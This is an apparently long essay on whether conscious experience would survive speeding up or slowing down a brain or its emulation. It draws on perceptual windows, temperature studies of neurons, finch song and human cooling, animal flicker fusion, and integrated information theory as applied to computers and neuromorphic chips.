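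Georg Northoff's temporo-spatial theory gives time an even larger role. According to Kent and Wittmann, a review of eight neural theories found that only this one explicitly includes integration over seconds to minutes. The theory relates consciousness to the brain's spontaneous activity, in which fast fluctuations are nested within slower ones. The slowest have frequencies down to 0.0001 cycles per second, or one cycle every three hours or so. The theory uses autocorrelation, which measures how closely activity at one time resembles activity some time later. Researchers have used this approach to study how consciousness breaks down under anaesthesia.

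Northoff's theory might seem to require particular frequencies, but it also describes the nested activity as scale-free, and that property survives uniform speeding. In scale-free activity, the power P at frequency f follows

P(f) = A / f^β

where A and β are constants. There is no special frequency at which the pattern changes. If the same activity runs k times faster, its power becomes

P′(f) = A · k^(β−1) / f^β

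Speeding up the activity changes the constant in front of the power law but not β, which determines how power is divided between slow and fast fluctuations. The autocorrelation also keeps its shape but covers shorter delays. In a real brain, the pattern holds only over a limited range of frequencies, and that range shifts with speed. At 1,000 times biological speed, fluctuations between 0.0001 and 1 cycle per second would lie between 0.1 and 1,000. A fast emulation could be conscious if consciousness depends on the nesting, but not if it depends on the frequencies. Conscious brains have both, so observing them does not show which matters.

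*A temporal access code to consciousness?* (Dresp-Langley, 2017) proposes that a purely temporal pattern of activity starts, maintains and ends a conscious state. In this theory, a state lasts about 300 milliseconds and is divided into about 50 bins of 6 milliseconds, each of which either contains a signal or does not. The length of a bin depends on how precisely neurons can time their spikes. If everything ran 1,000 times faster, the state would last 0.3 milliseconds and each bin 6 microseconds, but the number of bins and the possible patterns would stay the same. A theory that bases consciousness on timing can therefore work without requiring a state to last a fixed number of milliseconds.

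### The same windows at other speeds

The table applies two speeds to some of the lengths measured in people. The slower one is the K computer's.

| Measured in people | Usual length | 1,000 times faster | 2,400 times slower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap at which one sound becomes two | 5 milliseconds | 5 microseconds | 12 seconds |
| Simultaneity threshold in the 1932 experiment | 55 milliseconds | 55 microseconds | 2.2 minutes |
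| Long window for combining offsets | 450 milliseconds | 0.45 milliseconds | 18 minutes |
| Upper estimate of the specious present | 3 seconds | 3 milliseconds | 2 hours |

The windows in an ordinary human brain have the lengths they do partly because its neurons have particular time constants and delays. The human lengths alone therefore don't show that nothing could happen in experience within 0.45 milliseconds in a sped-up system (middle column), or that no present moment could last two hours in a slowed one (last column).

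The absolute-timescale and relative-dynamics views both predict that an ordinary brain will have the windows psychologists find. On the first view, experience needs processes of about those lengths, and human brains have them. On the second, the lengths result from how fast human neurons work. Since the findings are equally likely on either view, they don't favor either one, and measuring the windows more accurately would not change that.

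Variation between people is slightly more informative. Some of Drissi-Daoudi and colleagues' viewers had windows about one and a half times as long as others', and nobody supposes they were less conscious. So if experience needs a particular window length, the requirement must allow at least that much variation, though this doesn't come close to showing that it could allow a factor of 1,000.

Testing an emulation with the same display would not settle the matter either. Suppose an emulated viewer runs 1,000 times faster than a person. On an ordinary screen, each line would stay in view for 20 seconds of model time, so the viewer could easily report the separate offsets. If the display also ran 1,000 times faster, offsets 0.33 milliseconds apart would cancel in the viewer's answers, just as offsets 330 milliseconds apart do in a person's. A psychologist could measure the window from those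 answers, but they would be no better evidence about experience than an emulation's report that everything feels normal.

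## Cooled brains and fast-seeing animals: living nervous systems at other speeds

Living brains run at different speeds. A fever speeds up a person's neurons slightly and cold water slows them down, and the person can usually still report what the experience was like. Some animals react several times faster than people do. These differences are tiny compared with an acceleration factor of 1,000, but some of them occur in people, whose experience nobody doubts.

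### How temperature changes a neuron's speed

Neurons produce their electrical signals with ion channels, proteins in the membrane that open and close to let charged atoms through. To change shape, a channel has to pass through a less stable arrangement, and it gets the energy for this from the random jostling of the molecules around it. A standard equation from chemistry, the Arrhenius equation, gives the rate of such a process:

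rate = A · e^(−E/RT)

where E is the energy barrier, T is the absolute temperature, and A and R are constants. Few molecules have enough energy at any moment, so a small rise in temperature has a large effect. Warming a neuron from 27 to 37 °C raises its absolute temperature by only about 3 percent, but doubles the rate of a process with a barrier of 54 kilojoules per mole.

Biologists usually describe this sensitivity with Q10, the factor by which a rate changes over 10 °C. If a process runs at rate r₁ at temperature T₁ and at rate r₂ at temperature T₂, then

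Q10 = (r₂/r₁)^(10/(T₂ − T₁))

A process with a Q10 of 2 takes twice as long after 10 °C of cooling, and 2^0.65, or about 1.6, times as long after 6.5 °C. The table shows the same calculation for several processes. The value for the potassium channel comes from crabs. The others are mammalian values from Banerjee, Egger and Long (2021), *Using focal cooling to link neural dynamics and behavior*.

| Process | Q10 | Time taken after 6.5 °C of cooling |
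|---|---|---|
| A spike travelling along a nerve fibre | 1.3 | 1.2 times as long |
| A single spike, from start to finish | 2 | 1.6 times as long |
| Opening of one kind of potassium channel | 3 | 2.0 times as long |
| A voltage rhythm in the inferior olive, deep in the brain | 4 | 2.5 times as long |

Cooling therefore slows some processes in a brain more than others. Suppose a spike takes 10 milliseconds to travel down a long fibre, and a channel in another neuron takes 10 milliseconds to open. After 6.5 °C of cooling, the spike takes about 12 milliseconds and the channel about 20, so the two events no longer finish together. The BrainScaleS wafer has a similar problem when a user changes its speed, because the travel time of its spikes stays fixed.

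Cooling by up to about 10 °C slows most of these processes without stopping them. Cooling by about 30 °C can stop neurons from firing. Heating can cause seizures and lasting damage, so most experiments on brain temperature use cooling.

### A crab's stomach rhythm

Some circuits still keep the relative timing of their activity when they speed up or slow down. A crab's stomatogastric ganglion, a cluster of about 30 neurons that controls the stomach muscles, keeps producing rhythms after researchers move it to a dish. In one of these, the pyloric rhythm, three groups of neurons fire in a repeating sequence.

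Tang, Goeritz and colleagues (2010), in *Precise Temperature Compensation of Phase in a Rhythmic Motor Pattern*, gradually warmed seven of these ganglia from 7 to 23 °C. The rhythm sped up from 0.7 to 2.9 cycles per second, a Q10 of about 2.4 by the formula above (Tang and colleagues calculated 2.3 from the full set of measurements). Yet each group of neurons started and stopped firing at almost the same fraction of the cycle. An event 40 percent of the way through a cycle would come after about 570 milliseconds at 7 °C and 140 milliseconds at 23 °C.

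The processes that produce the rhythm sped up by different amounts, with Q10 values from about 1.6 to 3.8. The inhibitory currents in one neuron were almost five times larger in the warm ganglion, but the voltage dips they caused stayed about the same size.

This stability isn't automatic. Tang and colleagues simulated 1,270 versions of a rhythmic neuron and gave the opening and closing of every channel a Q10 of 2. Only about 60 percent kept firing in bursts and sped up steadily as the temperature rose, and about a third of those failed to keep the bursts at a constant share of the cycle. Equal Q10s for the channels were not enough because, as in the equations for an accelerated chip, the currents must also grow in proportion for the whole neuron to speed up uniformly. *Temperature compensation in a small rhythmic circuit* describes a model of the whole pyloric circuit that keeps its proportions,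 but only with suitable values for 31 conductances and 24 Q10s. An optimisation program found these values, because random guessing would almost never have produced a working set.

Real crabs probably owe their stability to evolution, since the water around them can range from 8 to 24 °C in one summer day. Schapiro, Rittenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Ih Block Reveals Separation of Timescales in Pyloric Rhythm Response to Temperature*, disrupted this stability by blocking one type of current. Some neurons then fired earlier in the cycle, and earlier still as the ganglion warmed. Another rhythm in the same ganglion, which moves the crab's stomach teeth, seems to depend on input from outside the ganglion. According to *Neuromodulation Enables Temperature Robustness and Coupling Between Fast and Slow Oscillator Circuits*, this rhythm did not speed up when researchers warmed only the ganglion,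 and one of its neurons fired for a smaller share of each cycle at 13 °C and above.

The pyloric rhythm is the closest living equivalent of a uniformly accelerated circuit, and its speed can change fourfold. It shows that nervous tissue can keep the same pattern of activity while the durations within it change. But hardly anyone thinks 30 neurons in a dish have experiences, so the rhythm cannot show that experience would survive the same change in speed.

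### Slowing a finch's song

A male zebra finch learns a song, or motif, of several syllables that lasts between half a second and a second. The song depends on a chain of brain areas. One, called HVC, sends signals to another, called RA, which drives the neurons that control the vocal muscles. In *Using temperature to analyse temporal dynamics in the songbird motor pathway* (2008), Long and Fee wanted to know which area sets the song's timing, and reasoned that cooling that area would slow the song.

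They fitted ten finches with a 0.7-gram electric cooler, whose two gold pads rested on the membrane over the left and right HVC. All ten birds sang more slowly when the device cooled their HVC, and their motifs became between 17 and 45 percent longer. Over the first 6.5 °C of cooling, the change was roughly proportional to the drop in temperature:

| Part of the song | Average lengthening per °C of cooling |
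|---|---|
| Whole motif | 2.8 percent |
| Sounds within a syllable | 2.9 percent |
| Start of one syllable to start of the next | 3.1 percent |
| Start of one motif to start of the next | 3.2 percent |
| Silent gaps between syllables | 3.7 percent |

The song therefore stretched almost evenly, apart from slightly longer gaps, and its sounds hardly changed in character. When Long and Fee cooled RA by up to 10 °C, the song kept its normal speed, once they corrected for a slight cooling of HVC. Yet in anaesthetised birds, the same cooling cut spontaneous firing of RA's neurons by more than half. HVC apparently sets the timing that RA follows.

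Banerjee and colleagues point out that cooling slows spikes in nerve fibres by about the same 3 percent per degree. They cite later evidence that HVC's neurons fire in a sequence whose speed depends mostly on how long spikes take to travel between them. If so, the song kept its proportions because a single process set its pace, not because everything in HVC slowed equally.

Uniform stretching also has limits. *Temperature Induced Syllable Breaking Unveils Nonlinearly Interacting Timescales in Birdsong Motor Pathway* reports that cooling HVC in canaries by up to 5 °C stretched the syllables, but further cooling broke many complex ones into shorter pieces. In Alston's singing mouse, cooling part of the motor cortex lengthened the song but not its notes. Banerjee and colleagues suggest that this area controls the song's length, while a deeper area produces the notes.

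Brain temperature also varies naturally. Aronov and Fee (2012), in *Natural Changes in Brain Temperature Underlie Variations in Song Tempo*, found that a male finch's brain warms by up to 1 °C in less than a minute when he sees a female. This warming largely explains why he sings about 3 percent faster to her than when alone.

### Cooling the speech areas of awake patients

Surgeons sometimes keep patients awake during brain operations to find and avoid the areas needed for speech. In *Functional Segregation of Cortical Regions Underlying Speech Timing and Articulation* (2016), Long, Katlowitz and colleagues cooled small patches of cortex during such operations on 16 people with epilepsy or brain tumours. The patients recited the days from Monday to Friday or counted five numbers, such as 21 to 25, while a probe cooled one patch for a few minutes. The team estimated that tissue 4 millimetres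 below the surface cooled by about 6.6 °C.

Cooling slowed some part of speech at 10 of the 39 sites the team analysed and sped it up at 6. At most of the other sites, cooling had no effect on timing. Cooling Broca's region, an area at the front of the left hemisphere, mainly changed the timing of speech, while cooling the nearby speech motor cortex mainly made speech less clear. At sites where individual speech sounds changed in length, vowels changed more than consonants, so the speech did not stretch as evenly as the finches' songs.

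These patients could talk and follow instructions while part of their brain was several degrees colder, so experience as a whole can survive that much local cooling. But cooling one patch, like speeding up only the alpha rhythm, changes how fast some brain processes run relative to others, so any effect on experience would be compatible with the relative-dynamics view.

### Body temperature and the sense of time

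A fever or a cold swim changes the temperature of the whole brain. In the early 1930s the American physiologist Hudson Hoagland noticed that his wife, who was ill with influenza, counted seconds faster when her fever was higher. He proposed that a chemical process in the brain acts as a clock. If warmth speeds up this process, a person with a warmer brain should think a minute is over before it is.

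Later research has mostly confirmed this pattern. *Feeling the heat* (1995) reviews experiments from 1927 to 1993 and finds that subjective time sped up with a higher body temperature in almost all of them, though few of them involved cooling. Hines, Poulter and colleagues (2023), in *Frequency matters*, describe three of the better-known studies:

- Hancock used a heated helmet to warm people's heads by 0.8 °C. When they tried to judge 41 seconds, they stopped after an average of 40 seconds instead of 46.
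- Baddeley asked 20 divers to count to 60 at one count per second. When they were 1.3 °C colder, they took about 70 seconds instead of 64.
- Aschoff kept people in an underground unit for several days and tested them as their temperature rose and fell naturally. A difference of a few tenths of a degree could change a 10-second estimate by a second.

All three effects go in the direction Hoagland predicted, but they differ too much in size to fit a single chemical clock. Baddeley's figures imply a Q10 of about 2, while Hancock's imply one of nearly 6. When Hancock's subjects judged one second instead of 41, the implied Q10 was only 2.5. Aschoff's example implies a Q10 of at least 8, even if the temperatures differed by as much as half a degree. These estimates are rough, because extrapolating from a change of one degree to a change of ten magnifies small errors. Still, as Hancock (1993) explains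 in *Body Temperature Influences on Time Perception*, a strict version of the chemical clock hypothesis requires the same relation between temperature and time for every person tested.

The effect could also come from arousal, because heat is stressful, and stress or excitement alone can change people's estimates of time. *Feeling the heat* considers this the most promising explanation. In *Core body temperature speeds up temporal processing and choice behavior under deadlines* (van Maanen, van der Mijn and colleagues, 2019), people sat up to their necks in water at 38 °C and reproduced an interval they had learned beforehand. Their reproductions became shorter as their bodies warmed, but their hearts also beat faster. Baddeley's divers are better evidence against the arousal explanation, since their counting was more closely related to their temperature than to their heart rate. Van Maanen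 and colleagues add that some earlier studies did not control for fatigue or the time of day.

Counting is another problem, because most of the older studies used intervals of less than 100 seconds, which people probably judged by counting. During operations, Long and colleagues found that cooling a small patch of speech cortex can slow counting aloud even when the rest of the brain is at its normal temperature. A diver who counts slowly may therefore have slow speech areas rather than a slow general clock.

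Hines and colleagues suggest that the clock is the theta rhythm of the hippocampus, a part of the brain important for memory. In rats, this rhythm of several cycles per second speeds up as the brain warms. If it works like the proposed alpha clock, people who time an interval by its cycles will stop sooner when they are hot. This is plausible, but it combines evidence on temperature and theta from rodents with evidence on temperature and time estimates from people.

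Like most research on time perception, these experiments measure how long people judge an interval to be, not how long it feels. If warming sped up the whole brain uniformly, both the relative-dynamics and absolute-timescale views would predict that people would stop too early by the laboratory clock.

### Awareness in a cold body

Experiments rarely cool volunteers below a core temperature of about 33 °C, so most of what doctors know about colder people comes from accidents. *Human Psychological Performance in Cold Environments* reports that people calculate about 175 percent more slowly at 34.2 °C. Below about 35 °C they may become confused and incoherent, and some hallucinate. Near 30 °C, a person may need 15 to 30 seconds to touch their own nose, which normally takes less than a second.

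Slower chemistry alone cannot explain such large effects. With a Q10 of 2, cooling from 37 to 34.2 °C makes a process take only about 21 percent longer, and cooling to 30 °C makes it take 1.6 times as long. Even with a Q10 of 4, it takes only 2.6 times as long at 30 °C. Stiff muscles account for some of the delay in touching the nose. The confusion and hallucinations suggest that cooling disrupts how the brain's processes work together, as well as slowing them.

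People usually lose consciousness when cooled to somewhere below 30 °C, and both views can explain this. A supporter of the absolute-timescale view might say that neural processes have become too slow for experience. A supporter of relative dynamics would expect the same result, because cooling also changes the relative timing of those processes and eventually stops neurons from firing. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers would have to slow a human brain while preserving its relative timing, as happens when a crab's ganglion is cooled, and no one knows how to do that.

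### Animals that see faster than people

The critical flicker-fusion frequency is the rate at which a flashing light starts to look steady. Mogensen gives typical values of about 60 flashes per second for humans, 146 for the pied flycatcher (a small songbird), and 200 to 350 for honeybees, dragonflies and flies. A flycatcher could therefore see flicker in a lamp that flashes 100 times a second and looks steady to a person.

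Some insects also react quickly. An assassin fly, which catches other insects in the air, needs 6 to 9 milliseconds to process an image and prepare a response. Human light receptors take 30 to 60 milliseconds just to start sending a signal to the brain. The fly's whole hunt lasts about a quarter of a second.

In 2013 Kevin Healy and colleagues found that small vertebrates whose bodies use energy quickly tend to have faster vision, as measured by flicker-fusion rate. Heart rate follows a similar pattern. *Sentience and clock speed* (Tomasik 2011) quotes an estimate that a cat, which weighs about 100 times as much as a mouse, has a heart that beats about a third as fast.

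Tomasik also discusses a model by Jan Karbowski that estimates average firing rates from how much sugar the brain uses. It gives 6.2 spikes per second for a mouse's neurons and 1.7 for a human's, a ratio of 3.7. Tomasik doubts whether firing rates are a good measure of how fast experience goes. The doubt is reasonable, because a neuron that fires more often is not necessarily faster. Its membrane may still take 10 milliseconds to lose most of its charge. Hari and Parkkonen also noted that the main brain rhythms have about the same frequencies in small and large mammals, so a mouse's brain is not simply a human brain running 3.7 times faster.

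Flicker fusion is an even less certain measure. It depends heavily on the eye, because later stages of vision can't recover flashes that the light receptors have already blurred together. Researchers can measure it with an electrode on the eye, but this doesn't show whether the animal experiences the light. The same person can also see faster flicker in bright light than in dim light, though brighter light presumably doesn't speed up their whole mental life.

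Temporal resolution also differs between the senses. People stop seeing a light flicker when each cycle is shorter than about 17 milliseconds, but they can hear two sounds as separate when the gap between them is less than a third as long. If both figures measured the rate of experience, one person would have two rates at once.

Some evidence also suggests that time can feel slower without vision becoming sharper. People in dangerous accidents often report that everything seemed to slow down. Mogensen cites an experiment in which Stetson and colleagues tested people during a frightening free fall and found that they were no better at distinguishing events close together in time. If felt duration can change in humans without a change in visual resolution, a fly's high flicker-fusion rate is weak evidence that time feels slower to the fly. Some philosophers still think that such differences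 should affect how much weight we give to animals' pains and pleasures.

### Von Baer's creatures

In the 1860s, the biologist Karl Ernst von Baer considered much larger differences. He thought that experience is a series of separate moments, and that we judge the speed of everything in nature by how quickly our moments follow one another. He asked how the world would seem to creatures that had as many moments in a lifetime as we do, but much shorter or longer ones.

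Suppose a creature's moments pass 1,000 times faster than a human's. A life of 80 years then fits into about 29 days. A creature born in winter might know of summer only from the records of earlier generations. The sun would seem almost still, and the creature would have to work out that plants grow and people walk, because it could not see them move.

For a creature 1,000 times slower than a human, a day would seem to pass in less than a minute and a half, and a year in under nine hours. Mushrooms would appear instantly, and animals would move too fast to see. William James retold this thought experiment in *The Principles of Psychology* in 1890, adding that the sun would cross the sky like a meteor and leave a trail of fire.

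Von Baer was right that a change of this kind would transform how the world appears, and speeded-up film of a growing plant gives some idea of it. But his thought experiment assumes that moments could become 1,000 times shorter and still be moments of experience. On the absolute-timescale view, the fast creature might have no experience at all. The thought experiment also assumes that experience comes in separate moments, which White and others dispute. If experience is continuous, there is no number of moments to keep constant over a lifetime, and von Baer would need another way to say how fast a creature's experience passes.

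### How far biology can change the speed

The best evidence that experience can occur at other neural speeds comes from people. A person with a fever of 40 °C has experiences, and so does a person at 34 °C who is shivering and somewhat confused. If neural processes double in speed with every 10 °C of warming (a Q10 of 2), they take about one and a half times as long in the colder person. So if experience requires processes of a particular duration, such as 10 milliseconds, that duration must be able to vary by at least that much.

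If other animals have experiences, they extend the range of speeds at which experience occurs. A flycatcher's flicker-fusion rate is 2.4 times a human's, and the fastest insects' rates are almost six times a human's. This evidence is weaker because the figures describe vision and scientists disagree about whether insects feel anything. A supporter of the absolute-timescale view can accept all of these figures by proposing a broad range of suitable durations instead of one fixed value, but would then have to explain where the range ends.

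Experiments on living tissue cannot test whether experience would survive a 1,000-fold change in speed. With a Q10 of 2, meaning that rates double with every 10 °C of warming, a change that large would require heating or cooling the brain by about 100 °C. The brain would cook or freeze whether or not experience depends on speed.

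## Integrated information theory applied to a computer's clock

Nobody can make a living brain run 1,000 times faster, but we can use a mathematical theory of consciousness to work out how that would affect experience. Integrated information theory is the best-developed such theory. The neuroscientist Giulio Tononi introduced it in 2004, and he and his colleagues have revised its mathematics several times. Its equations imply that speeding up every part of a system equally would not change its experience. But its supporters think that an ordinary computer simulating a brain has almost no experience at any speed.

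### Experience as a cause-effect structure

Tononi and Koch (2014), in *Consciousness*, begin with experience itself and list properties that they think every experience obviously has. One is unity, so someone who sees the word "honeymoon" sees a single word, not "honey" on the left and, separately, "moon" on the right. Another is definiteness, which means that an experience has certain contents and not others, and flows at one pace. They suggest that each moment of human experience lasts about a hundred milliseconds, and that no second stream, with moments of a microsecond or an hour, runs alongside it.

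They then argue that a physical system can have these properties only if its parts affect one another, so that its present state constrains both what it could have been doing just before and what it will do next. The full pattern of these constraints, for every part and combination of parts, is the system's cause-effect structure. According to the theory, an experience is identical to such a structure.

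Integrated information, or phi, measures how far a system is more than a collection of separate parts. To calculate it, one imagines cutting the system apart by replacing the signals that cross the cut with random noise, then works out how much less the system's present state constrains its past and future states. Phi is the loss from the cut that does the least damage. If some cut changes nothing, phi is zero and the system as a whole has no experience, though its parts might. Under the theory, a set of units has experience only if it has more phi than any other set that overlaps it. Such a set is called a complex. Two people in conversation influence each other, so the pair has some phi, but each brain has far more. Each person is therefore a separate subject, and the pair does not form a third.

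The calculation covers all the states the system could be in. A silent neuron can therefore contribute to experience, because its silence makes some pasts and futures less likely. If a drug prevented the same neuron from firing, the neuron would be just as silent but would contribute nothing. Supporters of the theory thus accept that a device could change an experience without changing the activity of any neuron, a conclusion that Gidon and colleagues found paradoxical in their replay experiment.

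### Two units that copy each other

Phi depends on transition probabilities, which give the chance of each possible next state for every state the system could be in. To find them, a researcher would have to put the system into every state in turn and observe the result, since watching it run would reveal only some of the transitions. Like a Turing machine's table of rules, a list of these probabilities contains no durations.

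Suppose two units, A and B, can each be 0 or 1, and at every update each takes the other's previous value. If A is 1 and B is 0, then one update later A is 0 and B is 1. Predicting either unit's next value requires knowing the other's current value, so if the connections between them are cut, the pair's current state no longer determines any of its next state. After two updates, each unit has its original value back, so its value depends only on its own earlier value. Someone who looked only at every second update would see two independent units and conclude that the whole was reducible to its parts.

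Suppose that all four starting states are equally likely and that, because real units make errors, each copy is correct 90 percent of the time. The table shows how much information the pair's present state gives about its later state, and how much of that remains when each unit's present state is used to predict only its own later state.

| Updates apart | Each unit depends on | Information from the whole pair | Information from each unit about itself, added up | Difference |
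|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The other | 1.06 bits | 0 | 1.06 bits |
| 2 | Itself | 0.64 bits | 0.64 bits | 0 |
| 3 | The other | 0.40 bits | 0 | 0.40 bits |

The difference in the last column is a simplified stand-in for phi, but phi is also zero whenever each unit depends only on itself.

The rows describe intervals of 1, 2 and 3 milliseconds if an update takes a millisecond, or 1, 2 and 3 microseconds if it takes a microsecond. The probabilities are the same in both cases, so every number in the table is the same.

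The result would differ if an observer used a fixed interval. Someone who checked the faster pair once a millisecond would see states 1,000 updates apart. Each unit would then depend only on itself, and so many copying errors would have built up that even this dependence would be undetectable. Tononi and his colleagues therefore compare different temporal grains and choose the one at which phi is greatest.

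### Choosing the units and the grain

Looking at every second update is the crudest way to coarsen time. *Intrinsic units* (Marshall, Findlay and colleagues, 2026) describes the theory's current method, which starts with micro units, the smallest units that anyone could manipulate and observe. Each micro unit has two states. A macro unit combines several micro units, several updates, or both, and also has two states. A rule assigns one of these two states to every possible sequence of micro states. For example, a macro unit made of two micro units over two updates might count as on only if both micro units were on at both updates.

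The number of possible rules grows rapidly with the number of micro units and updates. Two micro units at a single update allow 14 rules, not counting those that would leave the macro unit always on or always off. Over two updates they allow 65,534, and four micro units over two updates allow about 10 to the power of 77. In principle, the theory's supporters would search all possible units, grains and rules for the combination with the most phi.

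A macro unit must also have more phi than any smaller set of its parts. In one example, two very weakly connected micro units have a phi of 0.005 as a pair but 0.024 each on their own, so they cannot count as one unit. Without this requirement, a theorist could treat parts that hardly interact as one large subject.

In 2013 Erik Hoel, Larissa Albantakis and Tononi showed that grouping can strengthen a system's causal effect on itself, even though a macro state leaves out detail. In one of their examples, a unit responds to a burst, meaning two spikes in a row, by producing a burst of its own. Over a single time step, the state of two such units has an effect of only 0.16 bits on the next state, because it leaves out whether a spike belongs to a burst. If each pair of steps counts as one, with a burst as on and anything else as off, the effect is 2 bits, the most that two on-off units can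 have.

That measure did not account for integration. In 2016 Hoel and colleagues repeated the comparison using phi itself in small simulated networks, and found that phi could also peak at a coarser grain, both in space and in time. *System Integrated Information* (2022) helps to explain why. Phi is lower when a state can lead to many different outcomes, when many states lead to the same outcome, or when parts of the system are only weakly connected to each other. Grouping units can reduce all three problems.

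Marshall and colleagues confirm the result with the current formula. The second column of the table gives the highest phi they found without grouping.

| Example | Micro units | Macro units | How they grouped the units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two units | 0.005 | 0.788 | Both into one, over one update |
| Four units | 0.044 | 1.004 | Two pairs, over one update |
| Eight units | 0.135 | 1.118 | Two groups of four, over two updates |

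In the two-unit example, each unit has a 5 or 6 percent chance of being on after the next update, unless both are on now, when the chance is 95 percent. Each unit looks noisy by itself, but together they work like one switch that tends to stay in its current state. In the eight-unit example, the two halves copy each other, and the state of each macro unit depends only on one output unit. Engineers call defining a state this way black-boxing, because it ignores what the other parts inside are doing. Marshall, Albantakis and Tononi (2018), in *Black-boxing and cause-effect power*, had already found that such units could have more phi than their parts under an earlier version of the theory.

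Only the eight-unit example groups updates together, so it is the most relevant to time. The team did not test every possible grouping in either that example or the four-unit one, so another grain might have even more phi. The examples show that a coarse grain can have more phi than a finer one, but not that this happens in a brain.

### The grain of a human brain

Tononi and Koch expect the right level for human consciousness to be neurons over about 100 milliseconds, rather than molecules over nanoseconds. Marshall and colleagues suggest about 30 milliseconds, assuming the units are minicolumns, narrow vertical groups of neurons in the cortex. Part of the reason is that single neurons and molecules are noisy, so grouping them could make their effects more reliable. Perception also seems to fit, since people see the motion in a film shown at 30 frames per second but do not experience individual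 spikes from individual neurons.

Nobody has calculated phi for a human brain at any grain, so these figures are guesses that draw on what psychologists already knew about perception. Their agreement with perception is therefore weak evidence for the theory. Marshall and colleagues cite White's review of perceptual windows to support the figure of 30 milliseconds, but White concluded that different processes have windows of different lengths. The theory's mathematics can accommodate this, because the units in one complex may have different update lengths. White's conclusion is harder to reconcile with Marshall and colleagues' further claim that only one time scale matters to the conscious subject.

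If they are right about macro units, many small differences in a brain don't affect experience. A neuron could fire slightly earlier or more often without changing experience, as long as no macro unit changed state. This would settle how closely a fast chip would have to match a brain's activity, which the experiments on BrainScaleS left open.

The grain also shrinks when the whole system speeds up. Suppose phi is greatest over n micro updates of d seconds each, so the grain lasts n × d seconds. If the system runs k times faster, each update lasts d/k seconds. The transition probabilities don't change, so phi has the same value and is still greatest over n updates, but the grain now lasts n × d/k seconds. At 1,000 times biological speed, a 30-millisecond grain becomes a 30-microsecond one. On this theory, the 30-millisecond grain results from how fast human brains work and isn't a requirement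 for experience.

This conclusion is exact only if the smallest processes speed up too, and engineers cannot make electrons and atoms do everything 1,000 times faster. A fast chip might reproduce the brain's transitions at the level of minicolumns and so have the same phi at that level. But its physical details would differ from a brain's, and some finer grain within the chip might have more phi, in which case that grain would determine the chip's experience under integrated information theory.

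### A computer that simulates a brain

Tononi and Koch think that a simulated brain lacks the causal powers that experience consists in, just as a simulated giant star does not bend space around the computer running it. The computer is itself a physical object, so they also ask how much phi its components would have. Each transistor or logic gate takes input from only a few others and sends output to only a few, so they suspect that the computer would break up into many small complexes with little phi, which would exist at the very fast time scale of its clock.

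Findlay, Marshall and colleagues (2024), in *Dissociating Artificial Intelligence from Artificial Consciousness*, tested this idea on systems small enough to analyse. They modelled systems of simple on-off units, including a basic computer that used a stored program to simulate another system perfectly. The computer's cause-effect structure still differed from that of the simulated system, whatever that system did.

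This is good evidence about what the theory implies for such small computers, but a real processor has billions of transistors, and nobody could search all the ways of grouping them. According to *What we are is more than what we do* (2021), a physical computer would likely break down into many parts without any meaningful causal structure, whatever software it ran. Findlay and colleagues say only that, according to the theory, a computer could simulate the neurons in our brain without reproducing our experience.

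*Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* (2022) compares three circuits, each made of three on-off units, that all count to eight and go through equivalent sequences of internal states. Two are complexes, but one has a much richer cause-effect structure than the other. The third has a phi of zero as a whole, because influence runs only one way, from unit A to units B and C. According to the theory, the three would not have the same experience even if they ran at the same pace. IIT therefore conflicts with the relative-dynamics view if that view means that the order and relative timing of states are enough for experience, because in IIT it also matters how the parts cause those states.

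### Why grouping does not rescue the computer

The philosopher David Chalmers asked supporters of the theory why a conventional computer could not be conscious. As Campero and colleagues explain the puzzle, a conventional computer can implement a network of units with any transition probabilities, including a network with high phi. The theory's supporters search all possible groupings of a machine's components for the one with the most phi, so it seems they should find the simulated network among the macro units and count its phi as the computer's own.

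According to Campero and colleagues, phi is low at every level of description because the simulated units affect one another only through underlying components such as the serial processor. Marshall and colleagues' rules make this more precise. A component cannot belong to two macro units or carry the influence of two, because the calculation would then count the same causal power twice.

In a serial simulation, one processor carries every neuron's influence on every other. If a theorist treats each simulated neuron as a macro unit made of the memory cells that store its voltage, then under these rules the processor can carry influence for at most one of these units, and the calculation replaces the influence of all the others with noise. One neuron then affects the rest, but none of them affects it, so the whole has a phi of zero, as in the counting circuit whose influence runs only one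 way.

This is a good reason to deny that the computer has experience only if the rules are right. People who talk through a shared telephone exchange still influence one another, and a functionalist might say the same about neurons that share a processor. Tononi and his colleagues would reply that the exchange really does cause the conversation, so we must not also credit it to the callers as if each pair had a separate line. This way of counting causes is consistent, but it depends on their claim that experience is identical to causal structure, so it is unlikely to persuade a functionalist who rejects that claim.

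Bennett doubts serial computers for a different reason. Chord requires everything that contributes to a moment to be active at the same time, whereas in Tononi's theory even a silent unit can contribute. A faster processor would not solve the problem on either account.

### The same computer at another clock rate

Suppose a processor runs at a billion cycles per second and simulates a brain in real time, so that 30 milliseconds of model time take 30 million cycles. If an operator halves the clock rate, each cycle lasts two nanoseconds instead of one and the simulation takes twice as long, but 30 milliseconds of model time still take 30 million cycles. The small complexes in the processor go through the same transitions as before, only more slowly, and so have the same phi.

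Changing the clock rate does not turn these small complexes into a large one. The 2019 SpiNNaker machine simulated the cortical microcircuit in real time, but under integrated information theory this gives it no advantage over a slower computer. Integrated information depends on the machine's own physical transitions rather than on model time, and those transitions hardly resemble the simulated brain's.

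This assumes that one clock cycle is the right update to study. A slower clock only lengthens the time between transistor switches, so an analysis at a finer timescale would include more updates in which nothing happened. There is no obvious reason these extra updates would create a large complex.

If the clock stops completely, however, each memory cell keeps its own value and no longer responds to the others, like the copying pair observed at every second update. So a pause would seem to break up any complex whose parts can affect one another only while the clock runs. For such a complex, Shiller's thousand-year pause would be a gap without experience rather than one very long moment.

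### An analog chip with physical feedback

Tononi and Koch do not think consciousness requires living cells. They see no reason why neuromorphic hardware could not one day come close to our level of consciousness, provided it models the brain in its physical circuits instead of running software on a digital computer. They cite a 2014 experiment on one such device, Spikey, whose circuits run 10,000 times faster than neurons, and they set no limit on speed. *What we are is more than what we do* also states that an artificial silicon brain would be conscious in the same sense as we are if its causal structure were very similar to that of a natural brain.

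On a large analog chip, each modelled neuron would have its own circuit, and the circuits would affect one another through physical feedback loops. If their transition probabilities matched a brain's at the level of minicolumns, the chip could have about as much phi as the brain. At 10,000 times biological speed, a grain of 30 milliseconds in the brain would correspond to one of 3 microseconds on the chip.

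Analog neurons alone would not guarantee this. On the BrainScaleS wafer, groups of 64 neurons send their pulses along a shared line. The rule against shared carriers might remove many of these connections from the calculation, as it does in a serial computer. To satisfy the theory, an engineer might therefore have to give each neuron its own wiring. Noise and small differences between circuits would also change the transition probabilities, though not necessarily by enough to matter.

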